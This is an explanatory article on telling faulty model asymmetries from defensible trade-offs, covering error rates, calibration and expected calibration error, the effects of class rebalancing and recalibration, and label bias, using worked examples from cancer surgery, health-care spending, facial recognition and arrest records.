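# When a model favours one outcome: telling an error from an acceptable trade-off

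## What can be uneven in a model's output, and how it is measured

A predictive model estimates something that nobody can yet observe. Hospitals use such models to judge before an operation whether a tumour is malignant, banks to predict which borrowers will default, and courts to rate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Generative models instead produce text or pictures on request, but people can also count what appears in their output, such as how many of a hundred pictures of "a scientist" show women.

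Either sort of model may predict an outcome more often than it occurs, make one kind of mistake more than the other, or make its mistakes mostly about one group of people. Newspapers and researchers tend to call all of this bias, which can mislead, because some of these patterns are faults, some follow from a sensible decision about which mistake is worse, and some come from arithmetic and would remain in a better model. "Asymmetry" is a more neutral name for any unevenness in a model's output, because it doesn't imply a fault. Deciding whether an asymmetry is a fault requires a handful of definitions, several of which are easy to mix up.

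### Scores, flags and the four results

The outcome is the event or condition the model is built to predict. A case in which it really occurs is called a positive, even when the outcome is unwelcome, such as cancer or fraud. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. Most predictive models first give each case a score, an estimated probability between 0 and 1. Somebody then sets a threshold, and the model flags every case that scores above it.

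Once the true outcome is known, each case falls into one of four categories. A flagged case is a true positive if it had the outcome and a false positive if it did not. An unflagged case is a false negative if it had the outcome and a true negative if it did not. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the counts for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women for more extensive surgery, of whom 414 were true positives and 164 were false positives. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 were false negatives and 296 were true negatives.

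| Measure | Formula | In words | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (true positives + false negatives) ÷ all cases | How common is the outcome? | 434 ÷ 894 = 48.5% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) | Of the truly negative cases, what share did the model flag? | 164 ÷ 460 = 35.7% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | false negatives ÷ (false negatives + true positives) | Of the truly positive cases, what share did the model miss? | 20 ÷ 434 = 4.6% |
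| Positive predictive value (PPV) | true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) | Of the flagged cases, what share is truly positive? | 414 ÷ 578 = 71.6% |

Each of the four counts can be divided by the total for its true outcome or the total for its prediction. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) lists all eight resulting ratios. They come in pairs that add up to 100%. For example, the share of actual positives that a model identifies, which doctors call sensitivity and engineers call recall, is 100% minus the FNR.

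The most important difference between these measures is the denominator. FPR is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags, and FNR is the share of people with the condition whom it misses. PPV is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Van Calster and colleagues regard PPV as more useful in a clinic, since a doctor knows whether the model flagged a patient but does not yet know whether she has the condition. A healthy woman who had a bigger operation than she needed might reasonably care more about the FPR.

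People often confuse PPV and FPR, partly because two related terms, "false alarm ratio" and "false alarm rate", sound so similar. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a website on how to check weather forecasts, gives an invented example of 365 daily rain forecasts. The forecasters predicted rain on 120 days, and 38 of those days stayed dry. The false alarm ratio is those 38 days divided by the 120 rain forecasts, or 32%, which equals 100% minus the PPV. The false alarm rate is the same 38 days divided by all 260 dry days, or 15%, which is the FPR. A reader who sees "15% false alarms" in a report needs to know which total it refers to before drawing any conclusion.

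Calibration, the last of the basic measures, concerns the score and not the flags. A score is calibrated if, among all the cases with a score of 30%, about 30% turn out positive, and likewise at every other value:

share of truly positive cases among those with score *s* = *s*

Calibration within groups means that this holds for each group taken separately, which is a stricter demand.

### An example with two groups

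An invented example shows how these measures relate to each other. A model scores two groups of 1,000 people each, giving every person 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8. The outcome is unspecified for now. The scores are calibrated within both groups, so in each group 10% of people scored 0.1 are positive, as are 40% of those scored 0.4 and 80% of those scored 0.8.

| Score | People in group A | Of whom positive | People in group B | Of whom positive |
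|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 30 | 600 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 160 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 430 | 1,000 | 260 |

The base rate is therefore 43% in group A and 26% in group B, with 690 positives in all. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags only the people with a score of 0.8.

| At threshold 0.5 | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 400 |
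| True positives | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| False positives | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| False negatives | 190 | 180 | 370 |
| True negatives | 510 | 720 | 1,230 |
| FPR | 10.5% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| FNR | 44.2% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In both groups, four out of five flags are correct. But a truly negative person in group A is nearly four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, and the model misses a far larger share of the positives in group B.

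Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, does not show this. It is 75% in group A and 80% in group B, so by that measure the model serves group B better. But 74% of group B is negative, so a model that flagged nobody would be right 74% of the time there. Accuracy is less informative when the outcome is rarer.

A model can be calibrated overall but not within groups. Of the 700 people at score 0.4, 280 are positive, which is the expected 40%. If 220 of those positives were among the 400 people in group A and 60 were among the 300 in group B, a check on everyone together would not reveal a problem. But 55% of group A's people at that score would be positive, against 20% of group B's, so the same score would mean very different risks for the two groups.

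### Four asymmetries that look alike

The simplest measure of whether a model predicts an outcome too often or too rarely is the number of flags divided by the number of real positives, which forecasters call the frequency bias. In the rain example it is 120 ÷ 105, or 1.14, a slight tendency to forecast rain too often. In the two-group example it is 400 ÷ 690, or 0.58, so the model flags the outcome much less often than it happens. JWGFVR cautions that the ratio compares only frequencies. A forecaster who predicted rain on exactly 105 days, all of them dry, would have a perfect ratio. JWGFVR also accepts that deliberate over-forecasting can make sense when a miss has serious consequences, as with fog at an airport.

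Whether a model over-predicts or under-predicts an outcome may depend on whether one looks at its scores or its flags. In the two-group example, the scores add up to exactly 690, the true number of positives, and only the flags fall short. ADNEX's scores under-predicted cancer on average, since there were 1.23 times as many real cancers as its probabilities added up to. But its flags over-predicted cancer at the 10% threshold, where it flagged 578 women when 434 had cancer.

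A second asymmetry, easily taken for over-prediction, is that one type of error may be commoner than the other. In raw counts the two really are the same fact. True positives appear both among the flags and among the real positives, so they cancel out:

flags − real positives = false positives − false negatives

In the two-group example that is 400 − 690 = 80 − 370 = −290. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English language learners, uses the same idea for each group, taking the predicted rate minus the true rate as the model's net upward shift. This shift can be broken down into the errors that cause it, as FPR × (1 − base rate) − FNR × base rate.

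Because of the base rate in that formula, a model can make more errors of one type but have a higher rate of the other. The rain forecasters had 38 false alarms and 23 misses, but they called 15% of dry days wet and missed 22% of wet ones, so a wet day was more likely to get a wrong forecast than a dry one. The claim that a model makes more false positives than false negatives is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it compares counts or rates.

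A model can make far more errors of one kind than another without being defective. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX produced 164 false positives and 20 false negatives. That threshold reflects a medical view that missing a cancer is much worse than operating too extensively on a benign tumour.

Error rates can also differ between groups, which is measured by comparing one group's FPR with another's, and doing the same for FNR. In the two-group example, group A has the higher FPR and group B has the higher FNR. Who loses depends on what the flag does. If the outcome is fraud and the flag opens an investigation, innocent people in group A are investigated more often. If the outcome is an illness and the flag brings treatment, sick people in group B go without it more often. The score in this example is calibrated, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) states the general rule that a calibrated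 tool must produce unequal error rates when the groups' base rates differ.

*BRIDGE the Gap* adds a related measure, bias amplification, which is the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in the data. In the two-group example, the base rates are 17 percentage points apart, but the model flags 30% of one group and 10% of the other, a gap of 20 points. The model therefore amplifies the difference by 3 points, although every score is accurate. Those 3 points come from turning probabilities into yes-or-no flags.

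Real gaps can be much larger. British police forces search for suspects by comparing a photograph with more than 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the search software for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which published its *Summary* that December. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, this rate at a lower setting of the tool was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, a difference of at least a hundredfold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate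 version produced fewer potential suspects. By their account, the gap lasted partly because police wanted more leads, not only because of a technical fault.

Generated content needs separate treatment because no individual output is right or wrong. A picture of a male scientist is not a false positive. Only the whole collection can lean, and it can lean only relative to something, namely a reference distribution, the set of frequencies that one has decided to compare it with. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, put this as a subtraction:

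bias of an attribute = its share in the generated output − its share in the reference distribution

The measured imbalance depends on the reference used for comparison. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image models, and found that 76.4% showed men. They used two references, an even split between men and women and the actual make-up of the American workforce. Averaged across the 20 occupations, the workforce is almost exactly half women, so both references give nearly the same result for the total. For a single occupation, the choice of reference can determine whether the images show too many men or too few. In the three older models, 80–88% of the pilots were men. That is at least 30 points above an even split, but American pilots are 91% male, so by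 the workforce reference those models showed slightly too few men.

By both references, the images of scientists show too many men, since 82–99% of the images are male and 48% of the workforce is female. That 48% combines physicists (about 20% women), biologists (about half) and psychologists (about 75%), and it is unclear which of them "a photo of a scientist" should show. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that the share of men in generated images closely tracked the share in American labour data across occupations, but was about 12 points higher in stereotypically male ones.

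A third possible reference is the model's own training data. Zhang and colleagues trained image generators on labelled photographs and measured how far each attribute's frequency moved between the training pictures and the generated ones. For celebrity portraits, the average shift settled at about 0.7 points for attributes that a face either has or lacks, and never fell below 3.25 points for attributes that come in degrees. Part of the larger shift comes from how it is measured. A second model labels the generated images, and when many of them lie close to its cut-off, a small change moves many of them across it. Counts of generated content can therefore have the same threshold problems as ordinary prediction.

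The reference for judging a model's output has to be chosen, because it can't be calculated. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) treats any target distribution as normative, a statement about how things ought to look. It describes an image-generation system in which the user chooses the target, which stays open to inspection and audit. The system measures how closely the images match the target, but a close match doesn't make the target correct. Similarly, the formulas in the two-group example give the exact size of each difference. The model flags 290 fewer people than it should if flags were meant to match positives, it misses many more people than it wrongly flags, and its errors fall differently on A and B. The formulas don't determine which of these differences is a fault, which is a result of choosing the 0.5 threshold, and which would exist whatever anyone did.

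## Checking whether the model predicts an outcome more often than it occurs

A model can flag more people than have the outcome for two reasons. Its scores may be too high, or they may be accurate and somebody may have chosen a low threshold, as doctors do with ADNEX. Scores that are too high are a fault in the model, whereas a low threshold is a decision that people can defend or criticise. A reviewer therefore needs to check the scores before the flags, using cases with known outcomes from the population where the model will be used. These cases should include positives and negatives in their natural proportions.

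### Comparing scores with outcomes

The quickest check compares the average score with the base rate. In the two-group example both are 34.5%, so the model passes. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call this mean calibration. The check is uninformative on the developers' data, where the two averages match anyway. On data from elsewhere they often differ, because a disease may be much more common among patients at a university hospital than at a regional one.

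A model whose predictions are too high on average can select many more people for treatment. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two models of cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative) of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But Framingham's scores were too high. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206.

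Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the reviewer next sorts the cases into bands by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compares each band's average score with the share of its cases that turned out positive. Statisticians call a plot of these pairs a reliability diagram. Points on the diagonal mean that scores match outcomes, and points below it mean that the model over-predicts. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the band's average score rather than its midpoint, because the midpoint is misleading when the cases are concentrated near one end of the band.

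Small bands are noisy. If 100 people have a true rate of 40%, luck alone can easily produce an observed share anywhere from 30% to 50%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 positives and 200 negatives for a whole calibration curve. With fewer cases, they consider it defensible to rely on two summary numbers, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. Both use the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The intercept is the amount to add to every score on that scale to make the average right, so a negative intercept means that the scores are too high. The slope measures the spread of the scores, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low.

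The direction of the error is hard to guess in advance. One model of coronary artery disease came from data in which 31% of patients had the disease. When doctors in Innsbruck tested it on a group in which 44% had the disease, its scores were too high (the intercept was −1.04), although one might expect them to be too low where the disease is more common. They were also too extreme (the slope was 0.63).

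The reviewer should then repeat the comparison within each group, because a model can pass in every band and still be wrong about both groups. For example, a score of 0.4 meant a 55% risk in group A and a 20% risk in group B. This needs more data. Group B has 260 positives, enough for its own curve, but a sample half that size would have only 130. When nobody knows which groups to compare, the reviewer can use a variant that Lane calls a grouping diagram, which splits each band into the two sets of cases whose outcomes differ most.

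### Expected calibration error

Researchers often reduce the reliability diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between score and outcome, with each band weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over bands of (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |share positive in band − average score in band|

An ECE of 0.1 means the scores are off by 10 percentage points on average. ECE is convenient for comparing models, but it has several weaknesses.

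The formula drops the sign of each gap, so ECE doesn't show whether a model over-predicts or under-predicts. It also gives most weight to the bands with the most cases. When the outcome is rare, nearly everybody has a low score, so the few high scores, which lead to flags, barely affect the total. A useless model can also get a perfect result. One that gave all 2,000 people in the example a score of 0.345 would have an ECE of zero.

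*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors within a band can cancel out, just as they do in an overall average. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes ECE estimates from bands as biased and highly sensitive to the number of bands.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an extreme example of how fragile expected calibration error (ECE) is. Two kinds of case are equally common, one always negative and the other always positive. A model that scores both at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of the cases with that score are positive. If the scores change to 0.499 for the negative cases and 0.501 for the positive ones, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.499, although the model has hardly changed and now ranks the cases correctly. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) ran a similar simulation, grouping the scores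 into between 1 and 100 bands. The estimate switched between about 0 and 0.5 depending on whether the number of bands was odd or even. An odd number puts both scores in the middle band, where their errors cancel, while an even number puts a border between them.

Real models rarely behave this badly. ECE is still useful for comparing versions of a model on the same data with the same bands, but it shouldn't replace the diagram or the comparison of averages.

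### How rebalancing pushes scores up

Scores can be too high because the model is used on a population with a lower base rate than the one it was trained on, or because it was too complex for its training data. The most common cause of unintentionally high scores is probably rebalancing, a step that developers take deliberately.

When only 1% of cases are positive, an ordinary model with a threshold of 0.5 will flag almost nobody. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, and their typical uncorrected model missed every positive. Many developers understandably respond by balancing positives and negatives in training. Undersampling discards negatives at random, oversampling copies positives at random, and class weights leave the data alone but make each error on a positive count for more.

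SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new positives by taking a real positive, picking one of its nearest neighbours among the other positives, and placing a new case at a random point on the line between them. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite the original 2002 paper, more than 5,000 of them from 2025. Rebalancing is common in medicine too. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) identified 131 studies in which the rarer outcome made up less than 20% of cases. Of these, 45 changed the data, 11 changed the algorithm, and 75 did neither.

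The two-group example has 690 positives and 1,310 negatives, so undersampling to a 50:50 mix would keep 690 of the negatives, or 52.7%. The 700 people with a score of 0.4 include 280 positives and 420 negatives. After undersampling, all 280 positives remain but only about 221 negatives do, so the model learns that 280 ÷ 501, or 56%, of this group are positive, instead of 40%. Oversampling or weighting the positives by a factor of 1.90 would produce the same 56%.

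Discarding negatives at random divides their number by 1.90 at every score, which multiplies the odds of being positive by 1.90. For example, a score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, which become 7.6 to 1, or a score of 0.88.

| Accurate score | People | Score after rebalancing | Positives the new scores predict | Real positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 0.17 | 157 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 700 | 0.56 | 391 | 280 |
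| 0.8 | 400 | 0.88 | 353 | 320 |
| All | 2,000 | 0.45 on average | 901 | 690 |

The scores now fail the simplest check, because they average 45% and the base rate is 34.5%. They also fail the band-by-band check, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.106. The scores are too high in both groups, by an average of about 11 percentage points in group A and 10 in group B.

The effect on flags is much larger, because 700 people move from one side of the threshold to the other.

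| At threshold 0.5 | Accurate scores | Rebalanced scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,100 |
| True positives | 320 | 600 |
| False positives | 80 | 500 |
| False negatives | 370 | 90 |
| All errors | 450 | 590 |

Flagging those 700 people catches 280 positives that the model used to miss, but it also adds 420 false positives. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the extra flags are a mistake, because they add 140 more errors than they remove. Someone who thought a miss was much worse than a false alarm might choose the same 1,100 flags, but nobody made that choice here.

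Rebalancing didn't change the ranking of the 2,000 people. A threshold of 0.5 on the rebalanced scores flags the same people as a threshold of 0.345, the base rate, on the accurate scores. A developer who wanted more flags could have lowered the threshold and kept the accurate scores.

### The odds correction

The same reasoning gives a formula for undoing the change. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a case is positive, given its features, are the product of two factors:

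odds of positive = (how common these features are among positives ÷ how common they are among negatives) × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate))

Random undersampling and oversampling change only the base rate. The positives in the new training mix still look like real positives, and the negatives like real negatives, so the first factor stays as it was. Dividing out the training mix and multiplying by the real base rate therefore restores the right odds:

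corrected odds = model's odds × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) ÷ (positive share in training ÷ (1 − positive share in training))

In the example, the training mix has odds of 1 and the real base rate has odds of 690 ÷ 1,310, or 0.527. A rebalanced score of 0.56 has odds of 1.27. Multiplying those odds by 0.527 gives about 0.67, which converts back to a score of 0.4.

The factor can be very large when the outcome is rare. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, includes a suicide model whose developers gave deaths a weight of 124/125 and other cases 1/125. By this formula, those weights multiply the odds by 124, turning a risk of 1 in 1,000 into a score of about 11%. The formula also applies when the training mix differs from the population for other reasons, such as how an agency selected its cases. The training mix also matters for Amsterdam's welfare-screening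 model, discussed later.

Rebalanced test data can hide the problem completely, because 0.56 is the correct score in a 50:50 mix. The check therefore has to use data that nobody has rebalanced. Intharah and colleagues drew 300 applications of SMOTE at random and estimated that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting off the test cases. This also lets copies of test cases, or cases very similar to them, into the training data. They cite an investigation of more than 20 studies on preterm birth that had reported near-perfect results. Performance fell sharply when the investigators split the data before resampling.

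### What happened in real data

Much of the recent concern comes from a 2022 paper by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, though statisticians had already noticed that undersampling distorts probabilities. The team used logistic regression, which calculates a probability from a weighted sum of predictors, on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, 20% of them malignant. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 whether or not they rebalanced the data, so rebalancing didn't help to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. But it lowered the calibration intercept from about 0.06 to between −1.32 and −1.50, in line with the −1.44 given by the odds formula.

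At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected model detected only 31% of the cancers. Rebalancing raised this to between 69% and 75% but also produced more false positives. Lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, had a similar effect. In simulations of 24 situations, rebalancing distorted the predictions more when the outcome was rarer. The intercepts were −0.7 or lower when 30% of cases were positive and −4.5 or lower when 1% were, again close to the values from the formula, −0.85 and −4.6.

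Logistic regression is a simple method, and more flexible ones might behave differently. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) assembled ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes including diabetes, sepsis deaths and low blood sugar. They asked the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the mix of cases, and then tested each model on data with the original mix.

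Oversampling lowered the AUC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01, so none of the three improved the ranking overall. The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, so lower is better. It rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, oversampling left one model's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162.

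In one exception, undersampling raised the AUC for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but it worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. The study tried only 50:50 mixes, so milder rebalancing might do less harm.

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) trained random forests and gradient boosting models, which both combine many decision trees, on five public datasets with between 1.9 and 70 negatives for every positive. Liu repeated each test with ten random seeds. The averages are below, where F1 is a common measure that combines the PPV with the share of positives the model catches.

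| Treatment | ECE | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration (Platt) | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration (isotonic) | 0.025 | 0.846 | 0.508 |

Undersampling has the best F1 in the table and by far the worst calibration, so a developer who looked only at F1 would choose it. Calibration worsened most in the dataset with 70 negatives per positive, where undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this to the training set shrinking to about 50 cases, because another model trained on about 50 cases did equally badly (0.397). But both sets were half positive. Balancing the classes multiplies the odds by about 70, which turns a typical risk of 1.4%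 into a score of about 50%, so the change in class balance alone could account for most of the error.

Oversampling and class weights did much less harm here than the odds formula implies, probably because of the tree models. Trees can keep splitting the data until each final branch contains only positives or only negatives, and then extra copies of a positive don't change the proportions in its branch.

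The review by Intharah and colleagues helps explain why so many developers missed this. They examined 71 experimental studies, mostly of new variants of SMOTE, and none measured calibration. In their own comparison, SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of cases on a measure that depends on the threshold, but in only 49.7% on AUC, which does not depend on it. With the two tree ensembles they examined most closely, tuning the threshold without resampling did better than SMOTE even on the threshold-dependent measure.

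Some evidence favours oversampling. In the largest independent benchmark in the review, which covered 104 datasets, SMOTE raised the average AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. That benchmark didn't include strong tree ensembles, and a later study found that balancing helps weak methods but not strong ones. For a weak model, better ranking may be worth having if the scores can be corrected afterwards.

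### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

Recalibration means fitting a rule that converts the model's scores into accurate ones, preferably on cases the model did not train on. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that shifting all the log odds by one constant worked, bringing the typical intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) derives a correction for random resampling that needs no refitting. This correction generally gave much better calibration with the same AUC, for tree-based models as well as logistic regression.

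In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) found that rebalanced models over-estimated risk and that recalibration often failed to restore their calibration. They simulated 18 situations, with 2,000 datasets for each, and trained 30 combinations of algorithm and rebalancing method.

The two teams differ less than it seems, because both corrected only the intercept. Carriero and colleagues also got every intercept back to zero, but this left the slopes unchanged, and oversampling and SMOTE had made the slopes worse in the simulations with the rarest outcome. The 2022 simulations also found that SMOTE makes scores too extreme. A constant shift can't fix that, but Platt scaling can, because it fits a slope as well as an intercept. Isotonic regression, which fits any rising curve, can fix it too. When Liu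 tried both methods on the SMOTE models, the ECE fell from 0.061 to 0.021 with Platt scaling and to 0.025 with isotonic regression.

Those results are good, but they don't show that rebalancing was worthwhile. Liu didn't recalibrate the untouched models, which might have improved just as much, or the undersampled ones, where it was most needed. Recalibration also used up 30% of the training data, and the AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.848, slightly below that of the untreated model. Recalibrating with a rising curve can't repair a poor ranking, because it doesn't change the order of the cases. However, Carriero and colleagues found a few combinations, such as undersampling with random forests, that were slightly better after recalibration than models trained on the original data.

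Models trained with SMOTE need a fitted curve because the odds correction doesn't work reliably on them. When Liu applied the formula to gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE, the ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. The formula assumes that the positives in training resemble real positives, but SMOTE's synthetic positives don't, because they all lie on lines between existing ones. Intharah and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that the synthetic cases generally follow a different distribution from the real ones and become very sparse near its edges.

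A flexible model can learn to give high scores only in the small regions that the synthetic cases fill, and leave its other scores almost unchanged. The results fit this explanation. In the dataset with 70 negatives per positive, SMOTE raised the ECE only to 0.019, so dividing all the odds by 70 would correct for a shift that mostly didn't happen. In the diabetes data of Andersen and colleagues, the intercept after SMOTE was −1.81, whereas a full shift would have produced about −3.2. With logistic regression, which can't isolate small regions so easily, SMOTE did shift the odds by roughly the full amount.

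Somebody who takes over a rebalanced model can use the odds correction if the developers resampled at random and recorded the mix of outcomes in the training data. If the developers used SMOTE, or nobody knows what they did, fitting a recalibration curve takes a few hundred new cases with outcomes at their natural frequency. If the original data still exist, retraining on them and choosing a suitable threshold may be easier.

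## Checking whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters

The checks in the previous section compare a model's scores with recorded outcomes. If the records are skewed, a model can pass them all and still predict an outcome too often for one group. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call this problem label bias. A label is the outcome attached to each past case, which the model learns to predict. It is biased when it differs systematically from the outcome people care about. Random errors in the records matter less because they don't favour one group over another.

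### How a skewed record passes the checks

Suppose groups C and D have 1,000 people each, and 20% of each group commit benefit fraud. Investigators catch half of the fraudsters in C and 80% of those in D, perhaps because D's district has more inspectors. The records then contain 100 cases in C (10%) and 160 in D (16%).

A model calibrated to these records within each group gives an average score of 10% in C and 16% in D, matching the recorded rates both overall and in every band of the reliability diagram. D looks 60% riskier than C, although the two groups behave identically.

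The effect on flags can be larger. For example, each group might contain 400 people with a true risk of 35% and 600 with a true risk of 10%.

| | True risk | Score in group C | Score in group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 higher-risk people | 35% | 17.5% | 28% |
| 600 lower-risk people | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| All | 20% | 10% | 16% |

At a threshold of 20%, the model flags all 400 higher-risk people in D and nobody in C. If investigators follow the flags, they will catch more of the fraud in D and less in C, which will skew next year's records further.

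Checking calibration within groups can make things worse. If the model had no information that distinguished C from D, it would give higher-risk people in both groups the same score, 22.75%, the average of the two recorded rates, and so treat equally risky people equally. But compared with the records, that score would look too high in C and too low in D, and a reviewer who recalibrated each group separately would bring back the gap between their scores.

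If investigators caught 65% of the fraud in both groups, all the scores would be too low, but they would still rank people correctly, and a lower threshold would make up for the undetected cases. The comparison between groups is wrong only because the detection rates differ.

Records become skewed in three main ways. A proxy outcome may be accurate, but it measures something else, such as the money spent on patients instead of how ill they are. Biased recording captures the right event more often in some groups than in others, as in the fraud example. Selective labels exist only for people whom somebody chose to investigate, release or lend to. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

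### A proxy outcome: spending instead of illness

American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to find those patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The product didn't use race as an input. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and the software referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

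The product accurately predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

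Both findings can be true because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, but some Black patients may have found it harder to get time off work or travel to a clinic, and some may have trusted doctors less. An accurate prediction of spending therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

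To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the enrolment line with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which aren't known in advance, so the researchers also trained three models on the same data with different targets.

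| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The three models perform about equally well on ordinary measures, but the Black share of the selected patients nearly doubles between the first and the last. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the programme had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

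The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

In 2024, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data to test whether a model that still predicted spending could do better. They trained one model on all 150 available inputs and another on 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. Past spending predicts future spending well, but using it carries past differences in access to care into the predictions.

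### Biased recording: arrests instead of offences

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data show only whether the police arrested that person again. COMPAS, a risk tool whose error rates we discuss later, has this problem. Researchers often assume that arrests for violent crimes are the least biased, because the police have less discretion over them.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police forces in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, so they could calculate how often an offence led to an arrest.

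| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |

Arrest records distort murder the least of the five offences, because its arrest rate is high and differs little between Black and White offenders. The racial gap is also small for rape, but nearly three-quarters of the offences known to the police led to no arrest, so a model trained on arrests will badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders. Robbery has the largest relative gap, with White offenders arrested at nearly twice the rate of Black offenders. If a Black and a White offender each had a 20% chance of committing another robbery, estimates based on arrest records would be about 4% for the Black offender and 7% for the White offender.

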